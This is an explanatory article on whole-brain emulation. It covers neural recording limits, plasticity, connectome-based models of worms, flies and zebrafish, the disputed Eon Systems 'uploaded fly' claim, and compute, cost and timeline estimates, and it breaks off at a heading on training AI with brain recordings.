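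These recordings are slow. One large set of worm recordings captured 1.7 images a second, and the million-neuron mouse recordings captured about one. The usual microscopes scan a laser from point to point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each, and the image gets noisier unless the microscope takes fewer images per second. The glow also outlasts the spike. A widely used version of the protein takes about 150 milliseconds to lose half its brightness, and the fastest versions take about 40. In the example above, B's response depends on whether two spikes arrive 10 or 20 milliseconds apart, and such a recording would miss that difference.

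Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they usually record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons near the implant. Proteins that respond to voltage instead of calcium may eventually make it possible to record many more neurons at high speed, and researchers have already used them to record tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae. Their signal is faint, so they need bright light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

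Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be feasible. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using that relationship to set the parameters of a model built from a human brain scan. This seems the most plausible route, but it assumes that what holds for a fish's synapses also holds for a human's.

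### Copies that cannot learn

Everything so far treats the synapses as fixed, but in a living brain they are always changing. The changes that let a brain learn and remember, called plasticity, happen on very different timescales.

A synapse that has just been active may become weaker or stronger over milliseconds to seconds. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, it weakens because each spike uses part of a pool of resources, which then refills. If A's first spike used half the pool, the second would have about half the effect, and B wouldn't fire.

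Longer-lasting changes can persist for hours or days. A common model of them, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the time Δt from the arrival of a spike to the firing of the receiving neuron:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The constants A₊ and A₋ set how large the changes are, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be. A's second spike arrives 3 milliseconds before B fires, so the connection gets stronger. If each pairing added 1%, after fifty of them a single spike from A would be enough to make B fire.

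Whole synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks. In *The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level*, researchers labelled synapses and imaged them twice, 24 hours apart. By the second imaging, some synapses had disappeared and new ones had formed. Those that disappeared tended to be small.

Most whole-brain models leave out the lasting changes and keep the synapses as they were scanned. This is partly to save computing power, but mainly because nobody knows the right rules for changing them. A wrong rule could be worse than none, because it would keep altering the synapses that hold the accountant's memories. The simplest learning rules strengthen a synapse whenever the two neurons it connects are active together, and without a stabilising mechanism its strength grows out of control.

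If everything else worked, a frozen copy of the accountant could use what she knew on the day of the scan. It could recognise her colleagues, explain depreciation and perhaps spot a suspicious invoice. It could also keep a few figures in mind while the activity representing them lasted. But it couldn't learn a new client's name or get better at new software, and it would forget each conversation once the activity representing it ended.

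Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, is a partial comparison. He could talk normally and kept many older memories, but he formed almost no new memories of events. He could still improve at a manual task with practice, which a fully frozen copy couldn't do. An employer might get some use out of such a copy by restarting it every morning and giving it written notes.

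To learn the rules by which synapses change, researchers would need to know a synapse's state, everything that happened to it over the next hours or days, and its state afterwards. A connectome scan kills the tissue, so it can capture only one of these states. Live imaging can follow some synapses for days, but it doesn't show all the molecules that change them. Patch clamping measures a synapse's strength well, but a recording from one cell usually lasts minutes or hours. Researchers could give many similar dishes of neurons the same treatment and preserve them at different times, but they would be comparing different synapses, in conditions quite unlike a brain's.

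Existing rules fit only some laboratory results. The timing rule above, for example, does not capture how the effect depends on spike frequency or on bursts. More elaborate rules handle those cases by counting several spikes together or by modelling the calcium that enters the synapse.

### Which details matter

Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, individual proteins, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators among the things whose importance is still poorly understood. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often over wide areas and long periods.

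Work on the fly supports leaving most of this out. Shiu and colleagues ignored gap junctions, neuromodulators and the shapes of neurons, gave every neuron the same electrical properties, and tuned only one number, the strength of one synapse. Even so, 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. When they changed that number by 30% in either direction and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy stayed at 85% or above. Work on mammals also offers some support. *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* calls the integrate-and-fire model a useful description of cortical neurons in living animals and in the laboratory.

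Brains also seem to tolerate a lot of imprecision. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes how neurons constantly replace their ion channels, sometimes with different variants. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that synapses change size spontaneously, which has led some theorists to locate memory in the pattern of connections instead of in individual synapses. If the accountant remains herself while her molecules change, a copy presumably doesn't need to match their exact state at one moment.

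The fly result is weaker than 91% sounds. Much of the score came from a screen in which the model correctly predicted that most types of neuron would have no effect. Without that screen, the score is 84%. The model did badly where inhibition or neuromodulators mattered, and the behaviors it covered were simple reflexes. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in the highly stereotyped fly brain, whereas learning shapes much of what mammalian cortex does. Success with a fly's reflexes is therefore limited evidence about whether an emulation could reproduce a person's thirty years of accounting.

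Experiments on worms cast more doubt on the simple view. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of signalling peptides and receptors in this animal, which has only about 300 neurons, and none of those links appears in a map of synapses.

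A drawback of degeneracy is that crab circuits that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions break down in different ways at extreme temperatures, according to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*. A copy with workable but wrong parameters might likewise match the accountant on an ordinary day but diverge from her when she had a fever or hadn't slept. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports that a model of the crab circuit tolerates errors in synaptic strength better than errors in the neurons' own conductances. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for connectomics, because an electron microscope reveals more about synapses than about ion channels.

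For now, the simple view looks reasonable for short, inborn behaviour under normal conditions and unproven for anything a person has learned. Researchers could test it by removing details until a model fails. *ApproxBrain* (2026) proposes looking for the version of a connectome model that needs the least computation while keeping its errors on a task below a set limit for every plausible choice of parameters, because a model that works with one fitted set may work only because of that set. It also warns against removing neurons only one at a time, since a model may keep working without any one of several neurons but fail when all of them are removed. The same could be true of gap junctions and neuromodulators, in which case removing each separately would make both look unnecessary.

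## What brain models of worms, fish and flies have shown

Nobody has yet built a model that does most of what the roundworm *C. elegans* does, although it ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. The worm is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons, few enough for a home computer to simulate, and biologists published its wiring forty years ago, in 1986. Its behaviour includes finding food by smell, learning to avoid chemicals that have harmed it, and something much like sleep.

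### The worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its moving body. Its virtual worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that it can't react to what it meets because signals run only from its neurons to its body. Biologists had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers had to estimate the rest from related channels in other species.

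BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals both ways between a simulated brain and body. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Its developers checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings and set the parameters of the others based on their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in calcium recordings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Removing the synapses or gap junctions impairs its forward motion, so the connections contribute to the behaviour. However, the model covers less than half of the nervous system and only one kind of movement.

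The worm's biology is part of the difficulty. Few of its neurons seem to fire spikes, and many use smoothly varying voltages instead, so the integrate-and-fire model suits them badly. They also rely heavily on signalling peptides, which a map of synapses misses and no simulation in the 2025 survey included. Recording their activity is also hard because the worm's brain bends as it crawls, and software loses track of which neuron is which.

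Worms also differ from one another more than is often assumed. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two adults of the same age. A modeller who combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore arrive at parameters that don't describe any real worm.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the underlying mechanisms. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If more data keeps helping at the same rate, predicting for about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In 2023, another group proposed stimulating each neuron in turn and measuring its effect on the others, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

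### Flies that taste and see

Simple models have done better with the fruit fly than with the worm, although the fly has several hundred times as many neurons. The integrate-and-fire model by Shiu and colleagues has one tuned number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

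Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight of them could activate MN9. In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

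The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But only 14 of them had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

The model also made less obvious predictions. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. It also correctly predicted that certain touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a grooming neuron even though they connect to it directly.

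The best evidence that the model's results depend on the connectome comes from a control. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in all 100 simulations with the real wiring, but in only one when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

The model's design also explains some of its failures. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a living fly, some neurons probably trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the model can't reproduce that.

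The motion-detecting network that Lappalainen and colleagues trained has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and more than 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type share properties, which left 734 unknown numbers to adjust. The researchers trained the network on video clips, without recordings of neural activity, so comparing it with 26 earlier studies was a fair test. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction from the ten best versions was right for all of them.

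The 50 trained versions of the network had the same wiring and the same task, but they didn't all reach the same solution. In the group that performed best, a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies did the same. In another group it detected downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 in the first group and 5.316 in the second, so a network can evidently do the task almost as well when some of its neurons prefer the opposite direction from those in a real fly.

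This is one reason why a task-trained model isn't a copy of a fly. Another is that no fly has the wiring it uses. The researchers combined two partial reconstructions into a standard pattern and repeated it across 721 columns of the visual system, which removed anything peculiar to one animal. The model helps explain how flies detect motion, but it couldn't contain information about what a particular fly had seen.

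### Forecasting a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish allows a stricter test because researchers can record most of its brain at once. Google Research (2025), working with Harvard and the Janelia research campus, recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it saw a series of visual patterns. In the benchmark built from this recording, ZAPBench, a model receives a stretch of recorded activity and predicts what comes next. The model's score is the average difference between predicted and recorded activity, so lower is better.

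*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* reports that a network trained directly on three-dimensional video predicted neuronal activity better than methods that first reduce each neuron to a single series of values, which loses information about how the activity is arranged in space. According to *Aster* (2026), the best human-designed model for predicting one step ahead from a short stretch of activity scores 0.0182 and took 36 hours to train on 16 powerful graphics processors. Aster, an AI system that writes and improves scientific programs, produced a model with the same score using 190 times less computing power.

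The scores are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.0182 doesn't measure how much of a fish's brain has been emulated. These models learn patterns in the neural activity and don't use the fish's wiring. One model that AI helped to design, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), includes a learned "global brain state", which may not correspond to anything in the fish. In the terms used earlier, such models are simulations of neural activity. The more interesting test will be whether the forecasts improve when researchers can add the connectome of the same fish, which Google and its partners are mapping.

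### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across sand towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and eats, while a model brain lights up beside it. On 8 March, Michael Andregg, who runs Eon, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). But he added that it couldn't form long-term memories, and that the company hadn't been able to trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

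Millions of people saw the claim. Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined existing models. They used the brain model by Shiu and colleagues (Shiu now works at Eon) and fed it activity from the Lappalainen visual model. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly.

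The brain model and the body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. Touching food activated the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the engineers turned the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The body moved for 15 milliseconds, which changed what the fly sensed.

| What the viewer sees | What came from the brain model | What the engineers added |
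|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | Leg movements from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two kinds of steering neuron | The same controller, and a hand-chosen rule for how sharply to turn |
| Grooming | Activity in neurons that trigger antennal cleaning | The movements of the forelegs |
| Eating | Activity in MN9 | The movement of the proboscis |

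Eon compares these output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let a driver control the car without managing the engine. In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, and they work in groups, whereas Eon used a handful. The company calls the visual activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. It also says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

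The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model supplied the movements that impressed people. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it does not oppose Eon's general aim. It argues that a body already programmed to balance, walk and groom can make almost any signal look like behaviour, even the output of a random-number generator or a model of another animal's brain. The setting made this worse, because the fly met dust, a scent and food one after another and may have had only one sensible response to each. The foundation also points out that the lit-up brain in the video displayed the visual model's activity, while the Shiu model steered the body.

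Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. In comments quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he said the company had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He later called the video misleading and accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will one day really upload a fly. Robin Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's first comment.

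The critics are right to object to the word "uploaded". Lifelike movement doesn't require a copied brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an artificial network, trained to mimic real flies, that makes a virtual one walk and fly. Eon did connect a connectome-based brain model to a body, with signals flowing both ways, which is useful engineering. Its technical account describes this accurately, but far fewer people will have read it than saw the video.

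### Where the 91% and the neuron counts came from

The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour at university, couldn't work out what "91% behavior accuracy" meant. The figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, in which 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons would respond to a taste or make the proboscis move. The model had no body when the researchers tested it, and nobody had compared its walking with a real fly's. Eon's technical account reports no such comparison for the new fly either.

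In an announcement that Human Progress republished, Wissner-Gross says the same model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the light-activation test.

The reported neuron counts differ because of rounding and because they come from different maps. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeats Eon's first figure of over 125,000, the rounded number in the abstract of the 2024 paper. The model in that paper contained 127,400 neurons, all those that had been proofread in the version of the FlyWire map it used. Later versions have about 140,000, and Eon's technical account gives that number, so the company either updated the model or quoted the size of the newer map. The 166,700 in recent reports comes from a map of a different fly, a male. According to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete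 map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026), the male map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which FlyWire lacks.

### Doom, Mario and Beat Saber

The male connectome came out in early September 2026, and within days programmers had it playing video games. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game *Doom* on 6 September. Each frame stimulated the model's sensory neurons, and Wormuth mapped the resulting activity to the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons, which Wormuth hoped would teach the network to avoid damage. The next day Jessica Paquette posted a video of the connectome playing *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumps around and keeps running into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that others tried *Minecraft* and the rhythm game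 *Beat Saber*.

Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but, after looking at the code he could find, concluded that most of them don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* project's creator said that it had learned one song and failed on others, which suggests that it made little use of what was on the screen. Some programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others had trained the connections themselves. Either kind of training could produce the skill whatever the original wiring was, so Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point".

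Anyone who disagrees could test this by shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did. If the shuffled model plays *Doom* as well as the original after the same training, the score is not evidence about flies. Mineault does think the male map could make a difference to serious simulations, because it includes the nerve cord, which would let modellers connect the brain to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring. The nerve cord could then do some of what Eon's trained controllers did.

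### What a real emulation would have to pass

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten measures, and none did well on all of them. They argue that the field needs agreed tests that go beyond predicting activity, and Carboncopies wants similar tests. Their proposals suggest four tests, which are harder to fake when a model must pass all of them.

The first thing to test is internal activity, because an emulation has to work for the same reasons as the original. A fly has a ring of neurons that serves as a compass, in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have the same moving patch, and its neurons should also match a real fly's when the fly is doing nothing in particular. An earlier integrate-and-fire model reproduced the compass, so this part of the test is achievable. Matching every neuron at once isn't possible yet, because nobody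 can record them all.

Even a model that perfectly matches an animal's ordinary brain activity could do so by coincidence, just as the visual networks did their job with some neurons responding in the opposite way to the real ones. So researchers should also silence or stimulate neurons in both the living animal and the model, and check that the same things change. The Shiu model is strongest on this kind of test. Worm models can already be tested against Randi and colleagues' measurements of how signals spread between neurons.

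The copy also needs a body, because a brain that responds sensibly to isolated inputs might still fail when its own movements change what it senses next. The critics' complaint about Eon suggests a control experiment in which the same body is connected to a shuffled brain, or to a few simple rules, to see whether anyone can tell the difference. The tests should include situations the engineers didn't prepare for and should vary the animal's state, since a hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar.

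Reproducing an individual's memories is the hardest test, and the most important one for anyone who wants to copy a person. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, confirm that it had learned, and then preserve and scan its brain. Its emulation should avoid the smell, unlike an emulation of an untrained fly. The Lappalainen model would fail this test because its wiring is a standard pattern. The Shiu model uses a single fly's wiring, but it could be tested this way only if someone had checked, before the fly died, what it had learned.

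People would be easier to test on this. Before her brain scan, the accountant could write down a few things she had never told anyone or recorded anywhere, and seal them in an envelope.

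## Computing power, cost and dates for a human emulation

Even if a laboratory had scanned a person's brain and worked out how each neuron responds, it would still need a computer that could keep track of more than a hundred trillion synapses to run the model. The computing power required depends mostly on how much detail the model needs, which nobody knows yet.

### The sum

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power an emulation of a human brain would need at different levels of detail. They also projected when supercomputers would have that much power if they kept improving at their historical rate.

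| Level of detail | What the program follows | Operations per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Spikes and synapse strengths | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolism | The same, plus the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |

Their full set of estimates ranged from 10^15 operations a second, for a model that averages over groups of neurons, to 10^30, for one that follows protein complexes around the cell. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second. That is enough for the emulation in the first row of the table, but the one in the second row would need a machine almost 6,000 times faster.

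Zanichelli and colleagues describe two scenarios near the low end of this range. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, which weaken briefly after use. Both scenarios leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia, so even the second would produce an emulation that forgets each conversation.

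In the second scenario, the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per step and each synapse about 8. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that gives:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 345 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

Synapses account for 98% of the total, so simplifying the neurons reduces it very little. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives about 10^19 operations a second even for a human brain made of the simplest neurons. But more detailed neurons could raise the total greatly. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology figure is about 700 times higher because they allowed for far more than five compartments per neuron.

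### Why memory is the tighter limit

The second scenario would take about 209,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI. The company xAI built a cluster called Colossus from 100,000 of them. Its theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations a second would be enough for the scenario, but an H100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, as language models require. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, and for that kind of work an H100 performs only about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second.

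Moving the data is even harder. If each synapse needs 16 bytes for its current state, 170 trillion of them fill 2.7 petabytes. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to read all of this 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the program would need 9 million chips, and most of them would be idle while they wait for data.

The chips also have to send each other spikes, and the links between them are slow. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

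Programmers can avoid much of this traffic. Many neurons fire only about once a second, so at nearly every step nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to work out how its state has changed since the previous spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for updating at every step. The Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need updating at every step because their voltages never stop changing, but the total falls about 40-fold, to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The reduction is smaller if neurons fire more often. Few of the programs that run brain models on graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, work this way yet.

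A calculation posted on an internet forum in 2026 uses this to estimate the number of chips needed. It allows for long-term learning, which roughly doubles the data per synapse, and saves space by storing some values less precisely, for a total of about 3.5 petabytes. The program would rarely use most of this data, but all of it has to stay in fast memory in case a spike arrives. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulation running at the speed of a living brain would need about 40,000 of them. If the program could drop the brain's weakest synapses, 20,000 might be enough, or even 10,000.

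This is a rough estimate, and an AI model wrote most of the working. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the main doubt is about the assumptions. The calculation assumes that five compartments per neuron are enough and that the rules of learning take little computing power. For the lower figures, it also assumes that a brain can lose half or more of its synapses without harm. Nobody has tested that in a detailed brain model, and some of the accountant's less-used memories might depend on weak synapses.

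Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs for a brain simulated with the simplest neurons. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because both draw on the same 2025 survey and mainly count the memory that synapses need.

Adding chips wouldn't make the emulated accountant think much faster. With 20,000 chips, each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them. Each update covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so the emulation could run at most nine times faster than a living brain, and probably no more than five times faster including the time the chips need to exchange spikes.

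### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. All of them ran much slower than a brain, and none used the wiring of a real person's brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | About 4 million |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 |
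| Fudan University whole brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |

Eugene Izhikevich used only 27 ordinary processors, which took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. The machines couldn't store 1,000 trillion synapses, so the program regenerated each connection whenever it needed it. That works when the wiring comes from a formula, but the accountant's wiring doesn't come from one, so a computer would have to store it.

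The Japanese team built its cerebellum model using cell densities from anatomical studies and connections sampled from statistical distributions. They then checked the model against a reflex that steadies the eyes. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, but the neurons in this model had only about 80 synapses each on average.

Schons considers the Fudan model the closest anyone has come to a true model of the human brain. It ran on 14,012 GPUs and simulated about five minutes of brain time. It was slow mainly because GPUs had to wait for messages from other GPUs. The researchers estimated the model's wiring from MRI scans of one author's brain, with voxels three millimetres wide, and gave each neuron around 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They adjusted the model until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled fMRI recordings, reaching a correlation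 of 0.75 across the cortex. But each fMRI measurement averages over so many neurons that a model could match it well even if most of its neurons behaved wrongly.

Some engineers build the event-driven approach into the chips themselves. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, a little over 1% of a human brain's neurons but less than 0.1% of its synapses.

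### What it would cost

Scanning would probably cost far more than computing. Extrapolating from current prices, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. Even these estimates assume that software does almost all the proofreading. Reviewers needed 3.5 hours per neuron for the human fragment. At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

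The forum calculation is much more optimistic about scanning. It assumes that swollen tissue can be combined with faster light microscopes, which nobody has yet done. The scan would then take about 16,000 microscopes a year to complete. At a maximum of $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost about $4 billion.

The cost of working out how synapses change is the hardest to estimate. With neurons grown in dishes, a million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. No one knows yet how many measurements would be enough.

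| Step | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Emulating a brain with under a million neurons | $100 million to $300 million |
| Emulating a mouse brain | $1 billion |
| Scanning a human brain with faster light microscopes | $4 billion |
| Measuring how neurons and synapses change | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Running one human emulation for a year on 20,000 H100s | $350 million |

The first row combines Schons's figure of $100 million with the "low $100Ms" in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The last row assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which brings the whole emulation to $40,000 an hour.

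These figures add up to between $5 billion and $16 billion. A scan at present prices would push the total past $100 billion. Schons's own estimate for a first convincing human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, but Schons warns that costs could easily be ten times higher.

Emulation research probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, spending even the lowest total of $5 billion would take more than 160 years. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, too few to operate the scanning factory, which might need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its busiest. Companies developing AI spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but very little of that goes to work on brains.

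### When it might happen

Forecasters have given dates for several different things, which makes their answers hard to compare.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | A human emulation, if one ever arrives | Even odds by 2064 |
| Schons, 2026 | A convincing human emulation, but not of a particular person | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Survey of 67 experts, 2025 | Any computer system with subjective experience | Even odds by 2050 |
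| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| Prediction markets and computing trends, early 2026 | AI that can do most economically valuable work | 2030s |

The first forecast, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), simulates possible futures by drawing numbers at random. Each simulation draws a level of detail for the emulation, usually near electrophysiology, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future course for the price of computing. It also draws a date within 30 years when researchers begin scanning on an industrial scale, and how long scanning and neuroscience then take to succeed. Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

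Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. An earlier version, which used different data on computer prices, gave a 50% chance of emulation by 2059, so both 2059 and 2064 appear in discussions of the model.

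Sandberg acknowledges that the results mostly reflect his guesses about the inputs, and some of those guesses now look doubtful. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, and neuroscience in 35%. But if five compartments per neuron are enough, existing clusters could already run a brain, at least slowly, and researchers just don't know what to run. Sandberg points out that when knowledge is the last requirement to be met, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of seemingly no progress. Computing might by then be so cheap that people could run many copies at once.

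However, some of his earliest scenarios assume that scanning of whole human brains on an industrial scale would begin by late 2026. Nobody had begun by then, which rules those scenarios out.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a small fish within three to eight years, and of a mouse in the 2030s or perhaps ten years later. The date for a human emulation depends on those succeeding first. Schons also expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would not have any particular person's memories. An emulation of the accountant herself would come later, if at all.

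### Why AI will probably come first

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts for AI that can do most economically valuable work. They found that forecasts from several methods had moved earlier, and that some leaders of AI companies expected such a system within one to four years. Forecast dates depend heavily on how the AI is defined. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Several prominent forecasters have moved their dates earlier again since early 2026. Most current forecasts for AI are earlier than even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

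Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median answers gave machine learning a 50% chance and a brain simulation 15%, even though the experts thought consciousness was more likely to be possible in principle for a simulated brain (88%) than for machine learning (70%). The survey probably attracted people who take machine consciousness seriously, but that bias doesn't obviously favour one kind of system over the other.

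The participants' reasons were mostly practical. Machine learning systems already exist and make money, and investors keep paying for better ones. Large brain simulation projects have a record of missing their goals, including Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. A company can improve a language model without knowing how synapses store memories, and can sell one that is only partly successful, but an emulation is little use until the scan, the model and the computer are all good enough.

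Emulation could still come first if progress in AI stalled, or if governments stopped it for long enough. Hanson's 1994 guess that emulation would come first was reasonable before language models existed.

If AI does come first, it could bring emulation much sooner than the dates above. It could take over the proofreading, choose more informative experiments and write faster simulation programs. It might also make society rich enough to pay for the scan. Schons doubts that this would speed everything up, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which consist of handling tissue. The forum calculation estimates that even with AI doing all the thinking, a human emulation would take about six months if everything worked first time, and more likely over a year.

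Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. Researchers would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, because a mistake in a human scan would be permanent. Meanwhile, factories would have to make thousands of microscopes, while the world now produces only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Researchers would scan the human brain last, after cutting it into about 1.2 million blocks. Using 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000 would cut the scan from a year to three months, but neither more microscopes nor better planning would shorten the several weeks needed for gel to set, tissue to swell and antibodies to soak in.

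Six months therefore looks too short, since it leaves almost no time to find out whether the emulation learns properly.

 

An emulation of a mouse might behave correctly for a minute but, over a month, drift from how the original would have behaved. Researchers couldn't check this against the original, because scanning its brain would have killed it. They would have to compare the emulation with other mice, which would show only whether it learned as mice generally do.

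## Using brain recordings to train AI

A human connectome may be decades away, but researchers can already record activity in living brains and train a network to predict it without knowing how the neurons connect. Like the zebrafish forecasters, such a network is a simulation of brain activity, not an emulation. Several laboratories are running one now because it doesn't require a scan of dead tissue.

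### Predicting the neurons of a mouse

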